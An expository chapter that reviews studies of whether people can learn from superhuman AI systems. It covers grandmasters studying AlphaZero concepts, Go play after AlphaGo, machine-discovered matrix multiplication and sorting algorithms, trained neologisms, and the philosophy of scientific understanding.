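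## Teaching an agent's concepts to people

Human players play far fewer games than a self-play network does, and they also learn by studying other people's games and discussing what they see. Because they learn so differently, teaching them a machine's concept is a harder test than teaching it to an earlier version of the same machine.

Schut and colleagues tried this with four chess players who have won world titles: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The players studied AlphaZero concepts that had passed the filters for teachability and novelty.

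### Four grandmasters

Each grandmaster first attempted 12 or 16 chess puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside the moves that AlphaZero's search preferred. Finally, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues did not explain the concepts in words or reveal which puzzles belonged together. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

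| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The journal version gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but it also reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16.

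The players solved 11 more puzzles after the lesson than before, and one player accounts for five of those. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report stronger evidence, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the smallest value consistent with their counts is about 0.3.

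One grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on the concept behind AlphaZero's queen sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. In another puzzle based on this concept, AlphaZero prepares to advance the pawn in front of its own king. Players usually keep such pawns back to shelter the king, but this advance gains space and helps White's rooks attack the black king. The grandmaster missed the plan and, after seeing it, called the advance "not natural".

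After the lesson, the same player found AlphaZero's move in two new positions. In one, a bishop move forces a black rook to keep defending a pawn before White starts play on the other side of the board. In the other, Black improves a bishop and discourages a white pawn advance in a single move. Both moves fit the description of the concept, but grandmasters already know many quiet moves that restrict an opponent, so two correct answers are weak evidence that the player had learned something specific.

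The teaching seems not to have worked for another concept, which favours space and active pieces over material. Before the lesson, a grandmaster who was a pawn down found AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance near the king, but missed some of the slow build-up behind it. In a puzzle after the lesson, AlphaZero pushed a pawn on the far side of the board instead of trying to win back material. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move to try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there and kept pushing the pawn to weaken Black's position. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult and need more examples.

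### A concept or a style

Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero can make players look worse than they are. In their notes on the final puzzles, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another, which counted as wrong. Another move could also be as good as AlphaZero's, or better in practice. AlphaZero plays as if its opponent were perfect, and its training doesn't reward a quick win, whereas people have limited energy and often prefer a safer path.

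The scoring can also overstate players' understanding, because someone can predict AlphaZero's move without knowing why it is good. By the final phase, each player had seen 12 or 16 of its solutions. A player who noticed general patterns in them, such as giving less weight to material, could score higher on new puzzles without learning any of the concepts.

In the journal version, Schut and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. They respond that top players routinely look for such moves and so should be harder to prime than weaker players. That is plausible, but the study had no human control group to test it. Some of the AI students were taught from random AlphaZero positions, and a group of players could have been taught the same way.

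Another objection is that the puzzles differed between phases. According to the journal version, Schut and colleagues allocated them at random, so the final puzzles should not have been systematically easier. But with four puzzles per concept in each phase, chance differences in difficulty could easily change a score by one or two.

A small extension of the experiment could test whether players learn specific concepts or only AlphaZero's style. One player would study concept A, another would study concept B, and both would then solve new puzzles for A and B. If each improves mainly on the concept they studied, they have learned something specific to it. If both improve equally on A and B, they have probably learned AlphaZero's style or become used to the task. Some test positions should resemble the teaching examples but require a different plan, to identify players who apply the style without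 judging whether it works. An engine could also score each answer by how much it reduces the chance of winning, so that good alternatives would not count as failures.

The journal version reports no experiment of this kind, and its abstract calls the human study preliminary. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) overstate the evidence when they write that the study shows the concepts "were alien, but learnable". The players' comments show that they could follow at least some of AlphaZero's plans. One player explained that provoking Black's pawn to h6 gives White a target for a later pawn advance. But following a plan after seeing the solution is much easier than finding one during a game.

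### Professional Go after AlphaGo

If players can learn from superhuman programs, their play should improve. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for this improvement in 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They studied up to the first 60 moves of each game.

They used KataGo to judge each move, with this index of quality:

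quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo estimates a 52% chance of winning after its own choice and 49% after the player's, the player's move scores 97%. Average move quality changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol and the release of other superhuman programs. The analysis adjusts for differences between players, so stronger newcomers alone do not explain the rise.

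To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scored 50. The score should fall over time, because a growing database makes it harder to play something new early on. It fell for decades but jumped after superhuman programs arrived.

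Their regression also compares the quality of novel moves with that of other moves. The figures below are percentage points relative to other moves before the programs arrived:

| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Novel moves improved more than other moves but remained slightly worse. Each game has only one novel move by this definition. If a game contributes 60 moves, novel moves directly account for only about 3% of the average improvement. They could have helped indirectly by leading to positions that players handled better, but this regression does not test that. Shin and colleagues leave open whether greater novelty caused the better play.

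### Copying moves or judging positions

To test whether professionals had improved by memorising a program's openings, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved after 2016. So did moves made immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's choice, when a memorised sequence of best moves would no longer apply.

Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99% of games had produced a sequence that was new to the database, so players could rarely have been repeating a whole game from memory. Shin and colleagues ran a similar check on novelty by adding 600,000 moves from KataGo's games to the record, as if KataGo had made them just before superhuman programs appeared. If players had merely been copying such games, many of their moves would no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

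These tests make pure copying unlikely, but memory could still explain part of the improvement. Go players learn standard corner sequences and use them in many games, so a corner can be familiar even when the whole position is new. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also be its second choice or another program's first choice.

Using KataGo as the judge creates another problem, because a player who learned a mistaken preference from a similar program might score higher for it. KataGo's evaluations can be badly wrong, as they have been for rings of stones, though players are unlikely to build such a ring in the first 60 moves.

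The sudden change after decades of little progress is good evidence that the programs helped. It is weaker evidence that players learned concepts no person had known, because the programs could also have improved players' judgement just by giving them quick, accurate feedback on ordinary mistakes. Shin and colleagues had no comparable group of professionals without access to the programs, and their measures do not separate these explanations.

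Shin and colleagues note that other researchers have confirmed the improvement in Go. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) also cites work on Go openings that found subtler changes, which look less alien in historical context. In chess, the 2019 book *Game Changer* analysed in detail some of the ideas AlphaZero favoured. Schut and colleagues cite González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta (2022), who asked whether players had adopted them.

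Play can become more novel and less varied at the same time. Suppose most professionals switch to the same few previously neglected openings. The database contains few earlier games with those openings, so new games will soon differ from any on record and score high for novelty. Yet professionals as a group may be playing a narrower range of openings than before. To detect this, researchers could calculate the entropy of opening moves in each year, as McGrath and colleagues did when they compared human play with AlphaZero's.

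### Passing a strategy from person to person

A strategy that one person learns from a machine becomes part of human knowledge only if other people can learn it too. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with 1,155 people and a puzzle in which the best strategy looks bad at first.

Each player made ten moves through a network of 12 points joined by links. A link could cost 50 points or pay 0, 100, 200 or 400, and the player saw only the links leading out of the current point. Taking the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points. But a player who accepted three losses of 50 could reach a part of the network where links paid 400, for a maximum of

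3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

The researchers trained deep Q-learning agents, which are related to the DQN that plays Breakout, on 1,000 of these networks. Like the people, the agents saw only the immediate links. They learned first to take the largest immediate reward and later to accept the losses. Training took about five minutes, and the first human players practised on six networks in that time.

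Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations of five generations, with eight players in each generation. In half the populations, three of the first eight players were machines, and everyone else was human. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew some players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched their chosen player solve four networks, copied each solution and then tried the network themselves. Finally, they solved four new networks as a demonstration for the next generation.

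In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. When the first generation included machines, at least one person in the next generation always reached a score that required the strategy. The strategy lasted through every later generation in nine of these 15 populations and disappeared in the other six.

People who learned the strategy could apply it to networks they had never seen, and many could explain it. In each generation after the machines, about 30% to 50% of people wrote that they were deliberately accepting losses, while almost nobody in the other populations did. The machines' influence weakened over time. Populations that started with machines scored about 405 points more per network than the other populations in the first generation of learners, but only 229 more in the last.

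A group can keep a strategy even if many of its members fail to learn it. If each of eight learners has an independent 40% chance of picking it up from a competent teacher, the chance that all eight fail is 0.6⁸, or about 2%. The risk of losing the strategy was higher in the experiment because some learners had no competent teacher among their five choices.

Learners also have to recognise who is worth copying. Brinkmann and colleagues simulated populations in which machines discovered strategies 1,000 times as readily as people. The machines helped a hard-to-find strategy survive when learners copied the best performer they could see, but not when they chose a teacher at random. In the real experiment, 90% of the first learners in populations with machines chose to copy one. By the last generation of those populations, everyone's line of teachers began with a machine rather than a human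 player. This was useful because the machine's strategy was better. If high scores had hidden a weakness like KataGo's, copying could have spread the weakness and displaced safer strategies.

The strategy was also new only to the participants. The researchers knew it in advance and designed the task around it, removing about 9% of networks, those where taking immediate rewards beat a simple rule of accepting losses. In pilot studies, people found simpler strategies without help and failed to learn ones that required long, exact sequences of moves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can preserve a machine's discovery when it is hard to find but easy to learn, but it does not show how many real discoveries are like that. AlphaZero's plans seem harder to pass on, since even the researchers who extracted them struggled to describe what the examples had in common.

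### New words for machine concepts

People usually pass on ideas with words as well as examples. Chess players can discuss a "fork", in which one piece attacks two others at once, without describing every position in which it occurs. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing words for machine concepts. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to be informative. People could also combine it with ordinary language, for example to ask for more of one quality and less of another.

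They also argue that familiar labels encourage people to see human ideas in machines. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new name would remind people that the machine's version of sentiment may differ from theirs.

To teach a language model a new word, researchers add it to the vocabulary and give it an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. They put the word in a set of prompts and pair each prompt x with a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂. Training then adjusts only the embedding e to minimise

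average of L(x, y₁, y₂)

where L is a loss that falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim taught Google's Gemma model a human concept, diversity, by training a word for it. In one test, they asked the model to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma favoured 5 and 7 so strongly that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, whereas ten uniformly random guesses would have a 69% chance. Adding the word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

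In the other direction, the researchers trained a word for Gemma's own standard of a good answer. Gemma scored several of its responses to each question, and the researchers used the highest-scoring ones as preferred examples and the lowest-scoring ones as rejected examples. When asked for an "extremely good" answer, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma gave responses that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average. Adding "not" lowered the average to 3.2, although training had included no negated prompts. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused to give one. The refusal offers a clue to the word's meaning, but the researchers could also have learned from the scores that Gemma often rated refusals lowest.

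Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may be able to describe an unfamiliar concept with a longer phrase made of existing words, but argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. They also disagree with the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. They expect the concepts to diverge once machines surpass people, because such machines will do things that people do not yet know how to do.

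A more serious difficulty is that people can name a concept without understanding it. Calling the idea behind AlphaZero's queen sacrifice "concept 7" would not help a player use it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree, and say a new word needs to stand for something close enough to what people already know that they can learn it with help.

The model itself might be able to supply an explanation. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts in a later version of Gemma and asked the model what each word meant. To check an answer, they replaced the new word in a prompt with Gemma's description and measured whether the description had the same effect. The scores below give the share of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples that each prompt closed:

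| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to 12 questions, often worked nearly as well as the word. But a description that works on a model can mislead a person. The one for wrong answers is partly a request for random words, strings of characters and incomplete sentences. It had a stronger effect than the trained word, but a reader would probably not guess from it that the word meant deliberately incorrect answers.

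Some synonyms are even less helpful to people. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of its word for single-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened answers from Gemini, a larger Google model. Hewitt and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms. Other suggestions may reflect the embedding a word had when training began. The word for short text started with the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself.

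The hardest concept in the paper was a response to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People have no everyday word for this quality. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when the prompt contained the trained word, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. People could use the word to request such responses without knowing what made one response more probable than another.

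These experiments tested models, not people, and the researchers had defined nearly all of the concepts. The training method also needs a model that takes words as input, whereas AlphaZero takes only a chess position. A name for one of AlphaZero's concepts would therefore have to help the human student directly. To test this, researchers could give two groups of players the same puzzles and solutions, but tell only one group which puzzles shared a concept and what it was called. If that group did better on new positions, including some where the concept did not apply, the name and grouping would have helped them learn it.

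## Discoveries people can check without reading the network

AlphaZero's plans are hard to pass on because nobody can say exactly what they are. Other agents produce results, such as algorithms or proofs, that people can use without learning a new concept. Checking such a result can be much easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku puzzle, and people can do it without knowing what the network's hidden layers represent.

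### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The textbook way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. His method needs more additions, but it saves time on large matrices because a program can divide them into blocks and apply the method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks. Applying it at two levels, a program can multiply two 4 × 4 matrices in 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

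The algorithms save multiplications by combining numbers before multiplying them. For example, ac + ad + bc + bd takes four multiplications, but the equivalent (a + b)(c + d) takes only one. Doing this for a whole matrix is much harder, because each product is used in several entries of the answer and the unwanted terms have to cancel.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search into a game for one player and trained an agent called AlphaTensor, based on AlphaZero, to play it. The observation is a three-dimensional table of numbers, or tensor, that records which products the answer still needs. For 2 × 2 matrices it has 64 entries, of which eight are 1 and the rest 0. In each move the agent chooses three lists of numbers, which together describe one multiplication. List u combines entries of the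 first matrix, v combines entries of the second, and w gives the places in the answer where the product belongs. The game then updates the tensor S:

S_t = S_{t−1} − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the others. When only zeros remain, the moves add up to the original tensor, so they form a correct algorithm.

Each move earns a reward of −1, so Strassen's method has a return of −7 and the textbook method −8. An agent that runs out of moves before reaching zero gets a further penalty based on an upper limit on how many more multiplications it would need.

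For most sizes of interest, the agent has more than a trillion possible moves at each step, so the network proposes a sample of them for the tree search to explore. Google DeepMind (2022) writes that AlphaTensor started without any knowledge of existing algorithms and rediscovered Strassen's. But people had helped it a lot. They designed a network suited to tensors, exploited the symmetries of the problem and limited the numbers the agent could put in its lists. They also made practice tensors with known solutions by choosing random lists and adding up the results. Combining training on these examples with reinforcement learning worked much better than either alone.

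AlphaTensor's best-known result is a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices in 47 multiplications. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the count for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

A short program can check the 47-step algorithm by adding up the 47 moves and comparing the total with the 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries of the original tensor. Novelty is also easier to judge than in chess, because mathematicians publish the lowest known number of steps for each matrix size. AlphaTensor therefore went beyond what people knew, and no one had to interpret its network to show this.

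### What has overtaken these counts

AlphaTensor also found a way to multiply 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 in 96 multiplications, two fewer than the previous record. Within the same month, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in $\mathbb{Z}_2^{5\times5}$*, reduced this to 95 by rearranging AlphaTensor's algorithm until they could remove a multiplication.

Their basic step, now called a flip, applies to two multiplications that share a factor A:

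A ⊗ B ⊗ C + A ⊗ B′ ⊗ C′ = A ⊗ B ⊗ (C + C′) + A ⊗ (B′ − B) ⊗ C′

Both sides are equal, so a flip keeps a correct algorithm correct. If B and B′ are equal, the last term is zero and the algorithm needs one fewer multiplication. A program can make random flips until this happens.

Kauers and Moosbauer also started from the textbook method for 4 × 4 matrices, which uses 64 multiplications, and reached a different algorithm with 47. So finding a 47-multiplication algorithm doesn't require a neural network. But they already knew from AlphaTensor that 47 was possible, so they knew how far it was worth searching.

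| Problem | Record before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Record in 2026 | Method behind the 2026 record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 | Reinforcement learning |
| 5 × 5, modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 93 | Flips, restricted to symmetric algorithms |
| 4 × 4, ordinary arithmetic | 49 | 49 | 48 | Language models that rewrite programs |

Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$*, made random flips fast enough to get from 64 multiplications to 47 in an average of 40 seconds on one graphics processor. They also reduced the record for 7 × 7 matrices modulo 2 from 248 multiplications to 245. They didn't record the settings, random seeds or timing of the run that found the 245-multiplication algorithm. This would be a serious flaw in most experiments, but it hardly matters here because they published the algorithm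 and anyone can check it.

Flips have also reduced the number of multiplications for other sizes. In *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats*, Perminov (2026) reduced it for 79 of the 680 sizes he studied. Three months later, in *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*, Perminov (2026) reduced it for 207 sizes by combining flips with a way of building large algorithms from small ones. He also points out that algorithms found by AI often contain large whole numbers, fractions or complex numbers, which make them slower on real hardware. The number of multiplications is therefore an imperfect measure of an algorithm's usefulness.

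The 48-multiplication algorithm came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for more changes. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve does not train its models on the problem it is solving. Reinforcement learning may have helped make the language models good at programming, but the search did not use it.

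*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls AlphaEvolve's algorithm the first to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications. However, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) mentions a similar result, announced earlier, that required complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's original version also used complex numbers, but Dumas and colleagues found an equivalent that uses ordinary fractions. They have since found another version with smaller rounding errors, so people have been able to improve the algorithm without knowing how the language models arrived at it.

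Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to study how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply matrices grows as the matrices become very large. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system rewrote an optimisation program to find a better upper bound on this growth rate. A separate program then recalculated the bound in exact fractions to rule out rounding error as the source of the improvement.

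### Sorting routines, a learning rule and formal proofs

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues trained AlphaDev, another relative of AlphaZero, to write short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. The reward depended on whether the routine sorted correctly and how fast it was. AlphaDev sorted three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark, and five numbers in 42 instead of 46. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library reviewed and adopted the new routines.

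The usual routine calculates the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C, after an earlier step has ensured that B is no larger than C. The smaller of A and B must then be the answer, so AlphaDev's version saves an instruction by leaving C out of this calculation. A programmer can understand this and use it elsewhere without knowing anything about AlphaDev's network.

In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general kind of discovery, a learning rule that specifies how an agent should change its network after each experience. People designed the DQN's learning rule, which reduces the error in its predicted Q-values. Oh and colleagues replaced a human-designed rule with a second network that sets targets for the agent's policy and predictions. Some of these predictions had no assigned meaning, like free neurons,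 and the second network determined what they came to represent. They trained the second network so that agents learning from it would collect more reward.

The learning rule that researchers found using 57 Atari games outperformed existing rules on those games and also did well in environments not used to find it. The evidence comes mainly from the researchers' own tests, although they released code so that others could repeat them. Unlike AlphaTensor's output, the learning rule is a neural network, and its scores do not guarantee that it will work in a new environment. People can check its past performance without reading the network, but they may have to read it to predict where it will fail.

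AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind agent, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof started from a language model and trained on about 80 million problems that another model had translated into Lean, earning rewards for proofs that Lean accepted. For the hardest problems, it also generated many variants and trained on those before trying again.

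At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved a fourth, it reached silver-medal standard. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days to solve them, far longer than the contestants had. Lean checked its proofs, and the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions. Much of AlphaProof's success came from reinforcement learning, since it learned directly from its own successful proofs. But the people who set the problems already had solutions, so the proofs settled no open question.

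### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had not known whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof by an internal system that smooth motion can break down in this way, along with a version of the proof in Lean.

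According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours and generated roughly 130 billion tokens. Another model then spent 17 hours writing the Lean version. At that point, nobody had independently verified the result, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had not accepted it.

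Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof to be technically correct. That is encouraging, but a completed review would be stronger evidence. The Lean version should make the review easier, because if Lean accepts the file and it contains no unproved assumptions, reviewers mainly need to confirm that its definitions and final statement match the prize problem. Lean can't check this, since it would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement.

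It is also unclear how much the system owed to other people. International Business Times writes that OpenAI began the work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. OpenAI later learned that their result concerned different equations, and it acknowledges that they solved that problem first. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, notes that the mathematicians in the dispute had published Lean versions of their own proofs. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports rumours about where OpenAI's proof came from and says the company denied all the allegations. Even if the denials are true, hearing that a related problem had been solved may have suggested to OpenAI that this one was worth attempting,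 as AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication algorithm did for Kauers and Moosbauer.

If the proof is correct, the agents produced something no person had known. It is much harder to say how much reinforcement learning contributed, because none of the reported figures compares the system with the same model before reinforcement learning. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours can make a huge number of attempts, so the result doesn't show whether training let the model solve new problems or only made it more likely to find solutions the base model could already reach. The messages agents exchanged may also have contributed.

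### Whether a verified result adds understanding

James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written for humans" but could help the field after serious rewriting. Both had had two weeks with a badly written paper, so their comments aren't evidence that people can't understand the proof.

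If the proof is right, mathematicians have learned that smooth fluid motion can break down, but understanding requires more than learning a result. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn, Pollice and colleagues adopt a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, under which scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the full calculation. AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications add little understanding by this standard, because someone could check all of them and still have no idea whether 46 would be enough.

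Krenn and colleagues describe three ways AI could contribute to understanding. It can act as an instrument, like a microscope, that reveals things people could not otherwise observe. It can be a source of inspiration, producing surprising results that give people new ideas. Or it can be an "agent of understanding", which grasps something new itself and explains it to people. They think AI has already filled the first two roles but not the third.

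AlphaTensor's algorithms inspired people to find a more general one. Fawzi and colleagues were studying its algorithms for multiplying a special kind of matrix by a vector when they noticed a pattern in the small cases. They extended the pattern to every size, including sizes the agent never tried, and proved that the resulting algorithm always works.

Krenn and colleagues propose testing whether an agent understands something by having it teach a student. A referee then judges whether the student understands it as well as one taught by a human expert. This also tests how well the agent teaches, so a brilliant mathematician who explained things badly could fail. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), Barman, Caron, de Regt and colleagues instead propose asking people and machines the same questions about what happens, why it happens and what would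 happen if conditions changed. An agent could then show understanding without being a good teacher, but people would still need some way to learn what it knows.

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that it often doesn't matter if nobody can read the network. He distinguishes discovering an idea from justifying it. If the network's output is itself the evidence for a claim, the network needs to be trustworthy, so its opacity is a problem. But if people only get an idea from the output and then prove or test it by other means, the justification doesn't depend on the network.

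One example comes from knot theory. In 2021, Davies and colleagues trained a network by supervised learning to predict one property of a knot from several others, then looked at which of those properties most affected its predictions. This led mathematicians to a conjecture. Their first version was false, but they proved a corrected version, which would hold even if the network's predictions had been right by accident.

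AlphaTensor's opacity is harmless under Duede's distinction. The learning rule that Oh and colleagues found is a harder case, because anyone who uses it in a new setting has to trust the network. People don't have to trust the agents that wrote the Navier–Stokes proof, but if few people can follow it, its justification depends largely on Lean and on the translation of the problem. Duede's argument also concerns whether people are entitled to believe a result, and they can be fully entitled to believe it without understanding it.

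Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to understanding is usually a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to explain, which she calls "link uncertainty". A network that classifies photographs of skin lesions can help people understand skin cancer because doctors have independent evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to the disease. Without such evidence, a model may add little understanding even if people know exactly how it works. The decision tree for Pong, for example, was readable but would have misled anyone who thought the opponent's paddle caused the ball's movement.

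Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that people who want to explain something with a network need to understand the network to some extent. The skin example supports them in part. Doctors may know that appearance matters, but they can't learn anything new from the network about why it matters unless they find out which features the network uses. Florian Boge makes a related distinction in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2022) between not knowing how a network learned and not knowing what it learned. For a discovery, not knowing what it learned is the more serious gap.

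AlphaTensor's algorithms can be checked exactly, so they have no link uncertainty, but they explain very little. This is consistent with Sullivan, who doesn't claim that a secure link is enough. It suggests that mathematicians need something besides certainty, such as a general principle they can apply to other cases.

An AI system can solve a problem without finding such a principle. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes an experiment in which AlphaEvolve had to find a construction for every whole number n, but the researchers scored it only on perfect squares. It found the best construction for all the squares, sometimes by a method that worked but did not show why. For other numbers, its construction was only sometimes the best.

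Researchers could test for human understanding in a similar way. They could give one group of mathematicians a machine's proof and another group only the theorem, then ask both to solve related problems that the proof does not cover. If the first group did better, they would have learned something from the proof beyond the fact that the theorem is true.
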